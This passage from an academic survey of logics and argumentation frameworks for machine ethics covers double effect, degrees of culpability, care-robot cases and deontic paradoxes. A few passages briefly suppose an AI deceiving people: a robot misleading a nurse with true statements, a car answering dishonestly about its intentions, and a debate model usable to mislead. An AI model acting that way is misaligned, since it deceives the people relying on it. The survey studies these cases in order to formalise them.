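The doctrine of double effect permits some actions that cause harm, provided that the agent foresees the harm without intending it. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote a program that checks four conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
2. The good effects outweigh the bad ones by more than a set amount.
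3. The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad ones.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.

A fifth condition, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all, was left out because it requires reasoning about what would happen in other circumstances, which is hard to compute.

The program was tested on two trolley problems in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people. In the first, the agent can switch it to another track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the agent can stop it by pushing one person in front of it. Each death has a utility of −1 and the required margin is 0.5, so saving two people at the expense of one meets the second condition in both cases. To check the fourth condition, the program deletes every statement that mentions the person who would be killed and tests whether the other two would still survive. They would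 survive if the trolley were switched to an empty track, but not if there were nobody to push. The program therefore permits switching and rejects pushing.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that the deletion test is imperfect when the harm and the benefit involve the same object. This matters in medicine, because a drug's benefits and its side effects, such as nausea, happen to the same patient. Deleting the patient would remove the cure, so the test would presumably count the nausea as a means to the cure.

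Their clearest case for representing intentions separately involves two self-driving cars. Each must hit either a person or a dog, and each hits the dog. The cars are in the same situation, with the same utilities and available actions, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. Only the other car's action satisfies the doctrine. An observer also can't always work out intentions from utilities. Winning a million dollars has high utility for most people, but few intend to do it, because they know they are unlikely to succeed. A checker therefore needs direct access to the car's intentions. If the car is a black box, the checker can only ask it what it intends, and the answer may be dishonest.

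One can object that hitting the dog is the right choice for both cars, and that the second car's intention counts against the car, not the action. Atkinson and Bench-Capon reason similarly about speed cameras. They consider the objection that the government really wants the cameras in order to save money, but leave it out of the graph because it challenges the justification, not the policy. Leaving out the intention is reasonable if the only question is what to do. But someone who accepts double effect, or who wants to know whether to trust the second car in future, needs to be able to state the intention. Boissier and colleagues knew of no work on whether the usual rules for accepting arguments can express double effect.

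### What one agent believes about another

Rebecca's duty to speak up depends on the allergy and on her knowing that Uma believes giving the drug is right. If Rebecca thought that Uma had already seen the allergy and was about to change the drug, she would not need to interrupt. In Pacuit and colleagues' notation, an operator for Rebecca's knowledge precedes an operator for Uma's belief.

Lying has a similar structure. On the usual definition, a liar says something they believe is false and intends the hearer to believe it. A speaker can also deceive by saying only true things. Suppose a robot tells a nurse that a patient took his tablets on Monday, which is true, so that she will assume he has taken them since. This is deception because of what the robot expects her to conclude. The same sentence would be innocent if the robot knew she had already counted the remaining tablets.

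### Degrees of a guilty mind

In criminal law, guilt usually requires both a forbidden act and a guilty mind. *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (Broersen, 2009) starts from five grades of culpability in American law. From most to least serious, a person can act purposefully, knowingly, recklessly or negligently, or can be strictly liable whatever their state of mind.

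Let *s* be "the patient is safe", let [a]*s* mean that agent *a*'s present action guarantees *s* at the next moment, and let K mean "*a* knows that". We can then state which choices violate each kind of duty.

| Grade | Violation if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly | K[a]¬*s* | *a* knows that its action guarantees harm |
| Between knowingly and recklessly | K¬[a]*s* | *a* knows that its action does not guarantee safety |
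| Recklessly | ¬K[a]*s* | *a* does not know that its action guarantees safety |
| Strict liability | ¬[a]*s* | *a*'s action does not guarantee safety |

The formula for recklessness is too broad. Nobody can know that an action guarantees safety if it does not, so everyone who violates the strict duty also violates the duty against recklessness. Someone who guarantees safety without knowing it meets the strict duty but still violates the duty against recklessness. In law, strict liability should apply to the most people, because it allows the fewest excuses. The intermediate formula fits recklessness better, since the legal definition requires awareness of the circumstances.

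Broersen does not formalise acting purposefully, because the logic has no operators for goals or intentions. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) later added operators for belief and intention. Broersen also gives negligence no formula of its own. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person would have realised, and Broersen groups it with strict liability because what the agent actually knew makes no difference in either case.

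Knowledge can also affect whether an agent committed a forbidden act at all. In Broersen's example, a train passenger unknowingly carries a deadly contagious disease and fatally infects the person in the next seat. The passenger could have sat elsewhere but did not know they were spreading the disease, so Broersen concludes that they did not do so voluntarily. Knowing the rule is different from knowing what one is doing, and further formulas cover agents who know that they are committing a violation.

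### Three care robots

Suppose a care robot has promised a patient that it will keep what he tells it confidential. He mentions that he has not taken his heart tablets for three days. Missing them is in fact dangerous. The robot tells nobody, and the patient collapses. There are three versions of the case:

- The *informed* robot has read the leaflet and knows about the danger.
- The *misinformed* robot has records that wrongly list the tablets as vitamins, and it has no other source.
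- The *careless* robot has no information about the tablets, but it could have looked them up in a pharmacy database in a second.

Most people would blame the informed robot most (or whoever built it), the careless robot less, and the misinformed robot not at all. A VAF for the case might contain four arguments:

- *Danger* (truth): missing three doses of this drug can be fatal.
- *Harmless* (truth): people often skip tablets without coming to harm, so there is nothing to report.
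- *Report* (life): the nurse could prevent a collapse, so the robot should tell her.
- *Silence* (privacy): the robot promised confidentiality, so it should tell nobody.

```
Danger  →  Harmless  →  Report  ⇄  Silence
```

Every audience ranks truth highest. Nothing attacks Danger, so it defeats Harmless. If an audience ranks life above privacy, Report defeats Silence, the audience accepts {Danger, Report}, and all three robots acted wrongly. If it ranks privacy above life, it accepts {Danger, Silence}, and all three acted rightly, so neither ranking distinguishes between the robots.

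This holds for any VAF. Whether one argument defeats another depends only on whether the first attacks the second and on how the audience ranks their values. The preferred extensions depend only on the arguments and the defeats. Two cases with the same arguments, attacks, values and ranking therefore have the same preferred extensions. The modeller could rewrite Danger as "the robot *knows* that missing three doses can be fatal", and the verdict would stay the same unless an attack or a value changed with it.

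Philosophers distinguish an objective duty, which depends on the facts, from a subjective one, which depends on what the agent believes. A defender of VAFs could reply that the verdict is correct in the objective sense, because reporting was the right thing to do in all three cases, and that blame is a separate question. But a robot has to act on the information it has. The misinformed robot could not have constructed the argument Danger, and on Pacuit and colleagues' definition it had no duty to report. A system that reviews the robots' conduct afterwards needs to represent both kinds of duty.

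Under Broersen's intermediate formula, only the informed robot is at fault, because only it knows that its silence does not guarantee the patient's safety. But none of the formulas in the table distinguishes the misinformed robot from the careless one, since neither knows whether missing the tablets is dangerous. These two robots differ in what they could have found out. The logic can express this difference, because it can state that an agent has an available action that would result in its knowing something, but the definitions of the grades do not include such statements.

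### Can a modeller repair the graph?

The modeller can repair this most directly by adding arguments. For the misinformed robot, the modeller can add *Ignorance*, "the robot did not know about the danger", which has the value truth and attacks Report. If life outranks privacy, the audience accepts Danger, Ignorance and Silence, so the robot acted rightly. For the careless robot, the modeller can also add *Check*, "the robot could easily have looked it up", which attacks Ignorance and reinstates Report.

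These are sensible verdicts, although the careless robot now gets the same one as the informed robot. But they depend on where the modeller draws the arrows. Suppose that Ignorance attacks Danger instead of Report:

```
Ignorance  →  Danger  →  Harmless  →  Report  ⇄  Silence
```

The audience now accepts Harmless, so missing the tablets is safe because the robot did not know that it was dangerous. The definition of a VAF allows this absurd result. The modeller must also remember to add some attacks, such as one from evidence that the tablets are vitamins to the claim that a robot *knew* they were vital, because nobody can know something false.

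Another option is to add honesty as a value. Suppose the nurse asks whether the patient has been taking his tablets, and the robot incorrectly says yes. It may believe this because the patient told it so, or it may know that it is false. In an AATS+V, the state-transition model that supplies the arguments, whether a move promotes or demotes a value depends only on the value and the states before and after the move. If those states describe only the patient and what the nurse has heard, the mistake and the lie get the same label for honesty. To distinguish them, the modeller has to include the robot's knowledge in the states.

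Boissier and colleagues include honesty in a worked example that closely resembles the care-robot case. Their agent monitors a patient who does not want his doctor to know about his health, and it betrays honesty if it promises secrecy and informs the doctor. This rule does not distinguish a robot that lied, because it planned all along to tell the doctor, from one that promised sincerely and broke its promise when the patient's life was at risk.

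The remaining option is to settle the facts first, as Atkinson and Bench-Capon recommend. Their first critical question is "Are the believed circumstances true?", but the formal version only compares the assumed state with the actual initial state and does not represent anyone's beliefs. If the graph is built from the actual facts, it contains Danger for all three robots, and they get the same verdict. If it is built from the facts the robot knows, Danger is missing for both the misinformed robot and the careless one, so those two get the same verdict, and neither choice separates all three robots.

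Boissier and colleagues give their agent a list of the facts it knows. The agent assumes that the patient is risking his health if he eats sweets. If it has seen him eat sweets, there is one acceptable set of arguments, and the agent informs the doctor without promising secrecy. If it has not, there are three acceptable sets, in which it keeps the secret, informs the doctor without making a promise, or does neither. These three sets are the same whether the agent has watched the patient all day without seeing him eat any or has not looked at all, so the model gives it no reason to look.

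Structured argumentation can derive attacks from the contents of arguments, but only from conflicts that its formal language can represent. If "the robot knows that the tablets are vital" is a single unanalysed symbol, it has no logical connection to "the tablets are vital". With a knowledge operator, the first sentence implies the second. Evidence that the tablets are vitamins therefore attacks the claim that the robot knew they were vital, while "the robot did not know" does not attack "the tablets are vital".

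Writing "knows" as an ordinary relation in first-order logic does not work either. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe an investigator who knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe is the owner, but the investigator does not know that Moe is the killer. First-order logic lets us replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe", so it follows that the investigator does know that Moe is the killer, which is a contradiction. A knowledge operator has to block this substitution.

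Leturc and Bonnet (2024) write that no earlier work had combined modal logic and argumentation to reason about ethics.

### What a formalism must be able to express

1. **Truth, knowledge and belief.** "The tablets are vital", "the robot knows that they are" and "the robot believes that they are" need to be different statements with the right logical connections.
2. **Beliefs about other agents' beliefs.** Rebecca's duty to warn Uma depends on them. So does whether the robot deceives the nurse when it truthfully tells her about Monday's tablets.
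3. **Intention.** The two cars that hit the dog have the same options and utilities, so the formalism has to represent what each one intends.
4. **Duties that depend on information.** These include duties that new information can cancel and duties to find something out. The formalism also has to state who has the duty.
5. **What an agent could have done or learned.** Only this separates the careless robot from the misinformed one.
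6. **Attacks that follow from content.** The formalism should derive the attacks between statements about knowledge, intention and duty, so that the verdict does not depend on a modeller drawing each arrow correctly.

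## How can argumentation represent what agents know and believe?

Logicians have been combining modal logic with argumentation for about twenty years, mostly to model planning, debate and belief, and seldom with ethics in mind. Chesñevar and colleagues classify the results partly by what the modal operators mean (action, time, knowledge or belief) and partly by where the modal logic stands in relation to the arguments:

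- *Modal logic inside the arguments.* An agent uses modal logic to work out, for example, that a plan will succeed, and each such result becomes an argument.
- *Modal logic about the arguments.* The operators describe what agents know or believe about arguments, as in "the robot does not know whether the nurse has a counterargument".
- *Argumentation inside a modal logic.* Whether a modal sentence is true depends on what survives in an argumentation framework.

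*Logic-Based Approaches to Formal Argumentation* (Arieli, Borg and colleagues, 2021) similarly separates the logic that supplies the content of arguments from the logic that describes how arguments interact.

### Three ways to the pharmacy

*Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) puts dynamic logic, a version of modal logic, inside the arguments. Its example is a robot that has to fetch medicine for its user. The model consists of states joined by arrows, but here each arrow stands for an action. The sentence □ₐp is true at a state if action *a* leads from there to a state where p is true. The robot checks a plan by combining these operators in sequence. For example, if p is "the robot is at the pharmacy", □ₐ□ᵦp is true at home when doing *a* and then *b* gets the robot there.

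Three plans pass the check. Some of their steps are also labelled with the values they promote or demote: the neighbour's privacy, the robot's safety and the robot's physical condition.

| Plan | What the robot does | Promotes | Demotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | cuts through the neighbour's garden | – | privacy |
| Road | takes the normal path, crosses away from the crosswalk | privacy | safety |
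| Water | takes the normal path, crosses safely, steps into water | privacy, safety | condition |

Each entry in the last two columns becomes an argument for or against the plan, giving six arguments in total. Arguments for different plans attack each other, because the robot can follow only one. Arguments for and against the same plan also attack each other. As in a VAF, an attack fails if its target has the higher-ranked value.

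Suppose the robot ranks safety first, condition second and privacy last. The grounded extension then builds up as follows:

1. Nothing attacks the argument against Garden, because there is no argument for Garden. The safety arguments against Road and for Water have attackers, but only lower-ranked ones. The robot accepts all three.
2. The safety argument for Water defeats the argument against Water, and both safety arguments defeat the argument for Road.
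3. The privacy argument for Water has now lost its attackers, so the robot accepts it too.

The robot therefore crosses safely and gets wet. If it ranked condition above safety, every plan would face a winning objection, and the robot would stay at home. Its user would go without medicine, and no argument would count against this, because reaching the pharmacy has no value in the model.

Labelling the last step of every plan with a fourth value, health, and ranking it first does not solve the problem. The three health arguments then defeat one another, and each defeats the objections to its own plan. This gives three preferred extensions, one for each plan, and an empty grounded extension. Privacy and safety no longer affect the choice, so walking through the garden is as acceptable as the other plans.

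In a later version of the example, Chesñevar and colleagues allow an argument to be based on several values, which requires comparing sets of values. If sets are compared by their best members, {privacy, safety} beats {condition} and the robot goes through the water. If they are compared by their worst members, {condition} wins, and Chesñevar and colleagues report that the robot has no acceptable plan. However, their definition also creates an argument for Water based on safety alone. {safety} beats {condition} on either comparison, so the robot should still go through the water.

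Luo and colleagues derive attacks from the plans and their labels, which improves on drawing them by hand. They treat the whole model as the robot's own view of the world, so the robot's beliefs determine which arguments it has. The misinformed care robot, which mistook heart tablets for vitamins, would have a model in which silence does not endanger life. But their language has no operator for belief, so the robot cannot represent doubt about a step, and the language cannot express that the robot's model is wrong or that somebody else has a different one.

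### What does the listener know?

Epistemic logic can describe such differences if the possible worlds differ in which arguments each agent has. *Building an Epistemic Logic for Argumentation* (Schwarzentruber, Vesic and Rienstra, 2012) introduced this approach. It starts from one large framework containing every relevant argument, and gives each agent some of those arguments in each world. The sentence owns(*i*, A) means that agent *i* has argument A, and B*ᵢ* means "agent *i* believes that".

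Suppose a care robot and a nurse can both read a patient's chart, and the robot has also looked in his tablet box.

- A: The chart shows that he took his tablets on Monday, so he is presumably taking them regularly.
- C: Too many tablets are left in the box, so he is not.

C attacks A. The robot has both arguments. The nurse has A, and she also has C if she has counted the tablets, but the robot does not know whether she has counted them.

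```
        ↻                                    ↻
  w1: nurse has A and C  ◄─── robot ───►  w2: nurse has only A
```

The robot's arrows lead from each world to both w1 and w2, so it believes neither owns(nurse, C) nor its negation. By Dung's definitions, the grounded extension of the nurse's arguments is {C} in w1 and {A} in w2. The robot therefore does not know whether she wrongly thinks the patient is taking his tablets.

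The robot can settle the matter by telling the nurse argument C. Chesñevar and colleagues model a public statement of an argument, such as this warning, by adding it to every agent's set of arguments in every world. The nurse then has C in both worlds, and the robot knows that she accepts it.

The drawing leaves out the nurse's arrows, which must satisfy two rules. The first is that an agent has the same arguments in every world it considers possible, so it always knows which arguments it has. The second is that an agent that lacks an argument believes that nobody has it. The nurse lacks C at w2, so she must believe there that the robot lacks it too. Since the robot has C in both worlds, the model needs a third world where neither of them has it, and her arrow from w2 must lead there. This fairly represents someone who does not suspect that the robot is withholding anything.

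It is too strong as a general rule, because people often suspect there is an objection they cannot state. Schwarzentruber and colleagues give the example of a non-expert who has an idea and no counterargument, but thinks an expert may have one. They therefore add placeholder arguments, written ?₀, ?₁ and so on. The non-expert can then consider two worlds possible, one in which ?₀ attacks her idea and one in which nothing does.

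Placeholders help with the careless robot, which knew nothing about the tablets but could have looked them up. Suppose its only argument is that people often skip tablets without coming to harm. Under the original rules, it must believe that nobody has a counterargument, so it has no reason to check. Placeholders let it be unsure whether one exists, which gives it a reason to check. The logic still cannot express that the robot was able to check, or that it ought to have.

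The richer language is also harder to compute with. In the original language, a computer can test whether a description is consistent using memory that grows only polynomially with the description's length. With placeholders, the test takes exponential time in the worst case.

Both languages assume that all agents agree about which arguments attack which. Chesñevar and colleagues drop this assumption, so an agent can have two arguments and be wrong about whether one attacks the other. *Dynamic epistemic logics for abstract argumentation* (Proietti and Yuste-Ginel, 2021) adds further kinds of change, such as an agent privately searching for a counterargument, or updates that depend on how far agents trust a source. Its logic also covers simpler models of an opponent, including ones that list only the arguments and attacks the opponent certainly knows about and those it may know about. Each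 way of settling the uncertain items becomes a possible world.

Much of this research is about winning debates. Chesñevar and colleagues describe a debater who wants to surprise an opponent, and so chooses an argument that the opponent believes the debater does not have. An account of deception needs such beliefs about beliefs. But the model contains no duties, so a robot could use it equally well to warn the nurse or to mislead her. Its arguments are also only points in a graph. In w1 the nurse has argument A without believing its conclusion, and nothing in the logic connects either argument to a sentence about tablets.

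### Coalitions that could act but will not form

Chesñevar and colleagues present a logic of coalitions that places argumentation inside a modal logic. It builds on an existing operator, ⟨⟨G⟩⟩p, which means that the group G has a strategy that ensures p whatever everyone else does. A group may have such a strategy but never use it because its members will not cooperate.

In one example, Agent 1 wants outcome *r*, Agent 2 wants *s* and Agent 3 wants *t*. Agents 1 and 2 together can bring about *r*, while Agents 2 and 3 can bring about *s* and *t* at once. An argumentation framework with agents in place of arguments represents the conflicts. Agent 1 and Agent 2 attack each other, as do Agent 1 and Agent 3. Agent 2 also attacks Agent 3, but Agent 3 ranks higher, so this attack fails. The preferred extensions are {1} and {2, 3}.

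A new operator gives formulas of the form ⟨|G|⟩p, which are true if some extension includes a member of G and can ensure p. For example, suppose agents 1 and 2 could bring about *r* together, but no extension contains both, and neither {1} nor {2, 3} can ensure *r*. Then ⟨⟨1, 2⟩⟩*r* is true in the next step, but ⟨|1, 2|⟩*r* is false.

The difference between what a group could do and what it would do matters for group duties, such as the duty of Kitty Genovese's neighbours to call the police. But a belief about the other neighbours, rather than a conflict with them, apparently kept people from calling, and the coalition logic has no operator for belief.

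### Believing only what one has worked out

Argumentation can also determine what an agent believes, which offers a way to avoid *logical omniscience*. This is the unrealistic result that agents in possible-worlds models believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Suppose a robot believes that a patient's tablet box is not empty, and that it would be empty if he had taken all his tablets. Both beliefs are true in every world the robot considers possible, so in each of those worlds he has not taken all his tablets. In such a model, the robot therefore believes that he has not, even if it has never connected the two beliefs.

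The robot also believes every logical truth, however long the proof. Logical omniscience would distort judgements of blame. If a duty to report depends on knowledge, the logic does not distinguish a robot that fails to draw the relevant conclusion from one that draws it and keeps quiet, and both have the same duty.

Awareness logics keep the □ operator but interpret it as *implicit* belief, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe in the agent's place. They add a set of things the agent has actually considered. An agent *explicitly* believes a sentence if it implicitly believes it and is aware of it. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel (2021), in *An Awareness Epistemic Framework for Belief, Argumentation and Their Dynamics*, put ASPIC+-style arguments into this set, and define belief in four steps:

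1. Start with *basic beliefs*, which come from observation or a trusted source and not from inference.
2. Keep the arguments that the agent is aware of and whose premises it implicitly believes. Their deductive steps must be valid, and the agent must accept their defeasible rules.
3. Work out which arguments defeat which, as in ASPIC+. Purely deductive arguments are stronger than the rest.
4. Compute the grounded extension. The agent has an *argument-based belief* in the conclusion of every argument it contains.

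Starting with basic beliefs prevents a regress, because a good argument needs premises that the agent believes, and a rational agent's beliefs should in turn rest on good arguments.

Suppose the patient tells the robot he has taken all his tablets, and the robot accepts the rule that what he says is presumably true. It has looked in the box but has not thought about what it saw, so it believes him. If it then becomes aware of the argument from the box, that argument rebuts the one from his word. The argument from the box wins because it is deductive, so the robot changes its mind without observing anything new.

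In Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel's example, an agent believes that Harry is a British subject because he was born in Bermuda. To drop this belief, the agent has to learn that Harry's parents are foreigners, accept a rule that the inference from birthplace does not apply to children of foreigners, and become aware of the argument that applies the rule. The logic can therefore represent whether an agent went wrong because it lacked a fact, a rule or awareness of an argument.

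### The price of limited awareness

Before the robot thinks about the box, it believes that the patient has taken all his tablets, that the box would then be empty, and that the box is not empty. No two of these beliefs contradict each other, but they cannot all be true. Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel prove that their agent never has argument-based beliefs in two directly contradictory sentences. To guarantee that all its beliefs are consistent together and include everything that follows from them, they have to restrict rebuttal to the conclusions of defeasible steps and assume that the agent is aware of every possible argument. That assumption brings back the kind of ideal reasoner that the logic was meant to avoid.

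In an earlier presentation of the logic, Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel argued that these further standards are too demanding for an agent with limited resources. That is a reasonable description of people, but a patient who relies on a care robot might still expect it to compare what he says with what is in the box. Other models represent an argument by the set of possible worlds it leaves open. This makes consistency easier to guarantee, but an agent that believes one sentence must also believe every logically equivalent one, however complicated.

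The awareness logic comes close to distinguishing the misinformed care robot from the careless one. In this logic, a trusted source can announce a sentence to an agent only if the sentence is true and the agent considers it possible. The careless robot can learn from such an announcement that the tablets are vital, because it has no opinion about them, but the misinformed robot can't, because it is certain that they are vitamins.

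However, this difference depends on what each robot already believes, not on what it could have found out, so a robot with no information and no database to consult would also count as careless. The rule also means that nobody can correct the misinformed robot. An agent in this logic can gain or forget arguments, accept rules and hear announcements, but none of these replaces a false basic belief with a true one.

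### Arguments about other people's beliefs

Burrieza and Yuste-Ginel model only one agent. *An Epistemic Theory of Deductive Arguments* (Lorini, 2025) gives each agent a *belief base*, a finite list of sentences that the agent explicitly believes. These sentences can be about other agents' beliefs. An argument is a consistent part of this list that implies a conclusion and contains only the sentences needed to imply it.

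In Lorini's example, Ann wants to cycle to work on a bike with a flat tire. She believes that her husband Bob believes the tire is flat, and that if he believes this, he will fix it. She also believes that Bob believes she does not intend to cycle, and that if he believes this, he will not fix it. She therefore has one argument that he will fix the tire and another that he will not.

No world makes all of Ann's beliefs true, so under ordinary implicit belief she would consider no world possible and would implicitly believe every sentence. Lorini adds an operator for what an agent can deduce when it focuses on a chosen part of its belief base. Each of Ann's arguments is consistent within its own focus, so the conflict between them does not affect her other beliefs.

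This structure fits the case of the nurse Rebecca, who knows that a patient is allergic to the drug Uma is about to inject. Rebecca can argue that Uma believes the drug is right, that Uma will inject it if she believes so, and that Uma will therefore inject it. Lorini's language can express every step, but it has operators only for belief, so it cannot express the further conclusion that Rebecca ought to speak up. Chesñevar and colleagues list structured argumentation with operators for both knowledge and obligation as one of the combinations still to be explored.

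## How can argumentation represent obligations and permissions?

Once Rebecca sees that Uma is about to inject the wrong drug, she needs to conclude that she ought to speak up. To express this conclusion, a logic needs an obligation operator, usually written O, where O*p* means "it is obligatory that *p*".

Duties are awkward to write with the operator O. They conflict, and a single model of obligation cannot contain two opposite duties. Most duties also depend on conditions ("if the patient is allergic, change the drug"), which O cannot express. The hardest of these to formalise are contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when someone breaks another duty. For example, someone who breaks a promise has a duty to apologise.

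### Jones and her neighbours

The standard example comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm:

1. Jones ought to go and help her neighbours.
2. If she goes, she ought to tell them that she is coming.
3. If she does not go, she ought not to tell them that she is coming.
4. She does not go.

These statements are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. Most people conclude that Jones ought not to tell her neighbours that she is coming. Let *h* be "Jones helps" and *t* be "Jones tells them". The natural translation into standard deontic logic is:

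```
1.  O h
2.  O(h → t)
3.  ¬h → O ¬t
4.  ¬h
```

In this logic, something is obligatory if it is true in every acceptable world. In every such world, Jones helps (by 1) and tells them if she helps (by 2), so O*t* follows. But 3 and 4 give O¬*t*, so telling and not telling are both obligatory, which principle D rules out. *Reasoning With and About Norms in Logical Argumentation* (van Berkel and Strasser, 2022) mentions this as a typical problem for logics with a one-place operator.

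Rewriting the conditionals does not help. If 2 becomes *h* → O*t*, it is true simply because Jones does not go, and so is "if she goes, she ought to burn their house down". If 3 becomes O(¬*h* → ¬*t*), it follows from 1 alone, as does O(¬*h* → *t*), because Jones goes in every acceptable world.

A two-place operator repairs this. Write O(*q* / *p*) for "*q* is obligatory given *p*". The model now ranks the worlds from best to worst, and O(*q* / *p*) is true if *q* is true in all the best worlds where *p* is true. For Jones, we can use this ranking:

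| Rank | Does Jones go? | Does she tell them? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no |
| 4 | no | yes |

In the best world of all, Jones goes, so she ought to help. In the best world where she goes, she tells them, so O(*t* / *h*) is true. In the best world where she stays at home, she does not tell them, so O(¬*t* / ¬*h*) is true. All three duties hold, and her staying at home contradicts none of them.

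However, Jones wants an unconditional answer about what to do. With no condition, the best world is still one where she tells them. If we could drop the condition "given that she stays at home" because it is true, we would again get both O*t* and O¬*t*. The logic therefore needs another rule to determine which duty should guide her now. It also doesn't explain why the duty to tell has lapsed, and it still excludes dilemmas, because the best worlds cannot contain both *q* and ¬*q*.

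### Duties with a fallback

Argumentation can supply that further rule. Governatori, Rotolo and Riveret (2018), in *A Deontic Argumentation Framework based on Deontic Defeasible Logic*, build arguments from rules that establish facts (⇒c), create obligations (⇒O) or create permissions (⇒P). An obligation rule can list fallbacks, separated by the symbol ⊗. The rule "⇒O pay on time ⊗ pay with interest" means that a person ought to pay on time and, failing that, pay with interest.

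Their own examples use bare letters, but the Chisholm case fits the system:

```
r1:         ⇒O  help ⊗ not tell
r2:  help   ⇒O  tell
r3:         ⇒c  not help
```

The arguments come out as follows:

1. The first item of r1 gives an argument that Jones ought to help.
2. r3 gives an argument that she does not help.
3. Because the first item of r1 has failed, its second item gives an argument that she ought not to tell.
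4. r2 gives no argument, because nothing establishes that she helps.

"Jones does not help" does not attack "Jones ought to help", because people can fail to do what they ought to do. The reasoner therefore accepts both that Jones still ought to help and that, since she is not going to, she ought not to say that she will.

The argument in step 3 depends on the one in step 2, although r1 does not list "not help" among its premises. Governatori and colleagues therefore collect all the arguments a conclusion needs into what they call an agglomeration set, and an attack on any of them counts against the conclusion. If a neighbour reports seeing Jones on her way, this attacks the argument that she does not help, which puts the duty not to tell in doubt but does not affect the duty to help.

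### What is permitted when no rule mentions it?

Logicians call a permission strong when a rule grants it, and weak when it comes only from the absence of a prohibition. In *A Deontic Argumentation Framework Towards Doctrine Reification*, Riveret, Rotolo and Sartor (2019) write general legal doctrines, such as the doctrine that anything not forbidden is permitted, as defeasible rules, so that a person can argue for a weak permission too.

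They illustrate this with a park that vehicles may not enter except in an emergency, adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Suppose a vehicle is at the gate, and there are conflicting reports about an emergency. The main arguments are:

- *Ban*: this is a vehicle, and nothing shows that there is an emergency, so it may not enter.
- *Default*: nothing shows that entering is forbidden, so the vehicle may enter.
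- *Emergency*: there is an emergency.
- *No emergency*: there is none.

```
No emergency  ⇄  Emergency  →  Ban  →  Default
```

If only the first report existed, Emergency would defeat Ban and reinstate Default, so the driver could enter. If only the second existed, Ban would defeat Default, and the driver could not enter. With both reports, the grounded extension contains none of these four arguments. A system that labels each statement either "accepted" or "not accepted" would then classify entering as neither forbidden nor permitted nor obligatory, which is the kind of gap the doctrine is supposed to close.

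Riveret and colleagues therefore add a third label, "undecided", and prove that every action then has at least one deontic status that is accepted or undecided. The "undecided" label is useful to a judge, who can look into the reports and rule on them. It is much less useful to an autonomous vehicle at the gate, because even waiting is an action the vehicle has to choose.

The same framework represents contrary-to-duty obligations by treating a violation as a fact. If entering is forbidden and the driver enters anyway, there is a violation, and a further rule obliges the driver to stop. Any doubt about the ban therefore also applies to the duty to stop.

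The doctrine that whatever is not prohibited is permitted does not suit every field. It suits criminal law, where people need to know in advance what the state may punish. In private law, however, courts have sometimes made manufacturers pay for harm from defective products before any explicit rule required it. If a care robot shared medical records because no rule prohibited it, the robot would be relying on a doctrine that a hospital might well reject.

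### Arguments that a norm does not apply

van Berkel and Strasser take a different approach, in which an argument can attack the use of a norm. They write a norm as a pair (*p*, *q*), meaning "given the fact *p*, *q* is obligatory", and label every other sentence as a fact, an obligation or a constraint. A constraint is something that the obligations have to be consistent with. In the Chisholm case, "Jones does not help" is both a fact and a constraint, because the question is what she ought to do given that she stays at home. Four arguments matter:

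```
a:  fact: not help;  norm (not help, not tell)    ⇒  ought: not tell
b:  constraint: not help                          ⇒  norm (always, help) does not apply
c:  norm (always, help)                           ⇒  ought: help
d:  norm (always, help);  norm (help, tell)       ⇒  ought: tell
```

The derivation of b takes three steps:

1. Start with argument c, which applies the norm and concludes that Jones ought to help.
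2. Move the opposite of this conclusion to the left as a constraint. The result is "constraint: not help; norm (always, help) ⇒", with nothing on the right, which means that these reasons are inconsistent with one another.
3. At least one of the reasons has to go, so move the norm to the right and negate it. This is argument b.

b attacks every argument that uses the norm about helping, which means both c and d. Nothing attacks b. The set {a, b} is therefore the only *stable extension*, a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Jones ought not to tell, and if she asks why argument d does not oblige her to, the answer is that d relies on a norm that b rules out. van Berkel (2023), in *A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning*, calls answers of this kind deontic explanations.

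This system and the one with fallbacks agree about telling, but disagree about whether Jones is still obliged to help. In van Berkel and Strasser's system, the obligation no longer holds once the constraint is in place, while in Governatori and colleagues' system it holds and Jones is violating it. The first answer suits an agent deciding what to do next. Reviewing Jones's conduct requires the second, because the first doesn't record her violation.

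van Berkel and Strasser prove that their stable extensions correspond exactly to the results of an established logic of norms, constrained input/output logic. That logic looks for the largest sets of norms whose combined results are consistent with the constraints. It can identify such a set, but it does not give the reason why a particular norm is missing from it.

This system can handle dilemmas. Suppose Smith has borrowed a weapon from a colleague who plans to commit a crime with it. Smith ought to return the weapon and ought to prevent the crime, but cannot do both. Given this constraint, each norm provides an argument that the other does not apply. There are two stable extensions, one for returning the weapon and one for preventing the crime. Each contains a different argument that Smith ought to return the weapon or prevent the crime. This weaker duty therefore holds if sceptical reasoning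 requires the extensions to share only a conclusion, but not if they must share an argument.

Building norms into ASPIC+ as defeasible rules can give a different answer from van Berkel and Strasser's system. Suppose a care robot ought to visit a patient, ought to write a report if it visits, and ought not to write reports about this patient. In ASPIC+, nothing attacks the argument for visiting, so the robot ought to visit, and only the report is in dispute. In van Berkel and Strasser's system, the other two norms together give an argument that the norm about visiting does not apply. They regard the ASPIC+ result as "greedier", because it commits the robot to visiting before checking what the visit would lead to. The more cautious approach seems right if visiting would make wrongdoing unavoidable. But it also lets a minor rule about paperwork cast doubt on a duty of care, unless the system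 has priorities, which van Berkel and Strasser leave to future work. *Reasoning With and About Normative Conflicts* (van Berkel and Straßer, 2025) defines a later system that covers dilemmas, contrary-to-duty cases, exceptions in which a specific norm overrides a general one, and the interactions between them.

### Why not make forbidden actions impossible?

Smith's norms alone do not determine which of the two extensions to choose, but values might. In *Norms and Value Based Reasoning*, Bench-Capon and Modgil (2017) argue that agents should reason about the values that norms serve. They also criticise the two most common ways of making software agents obey norms.

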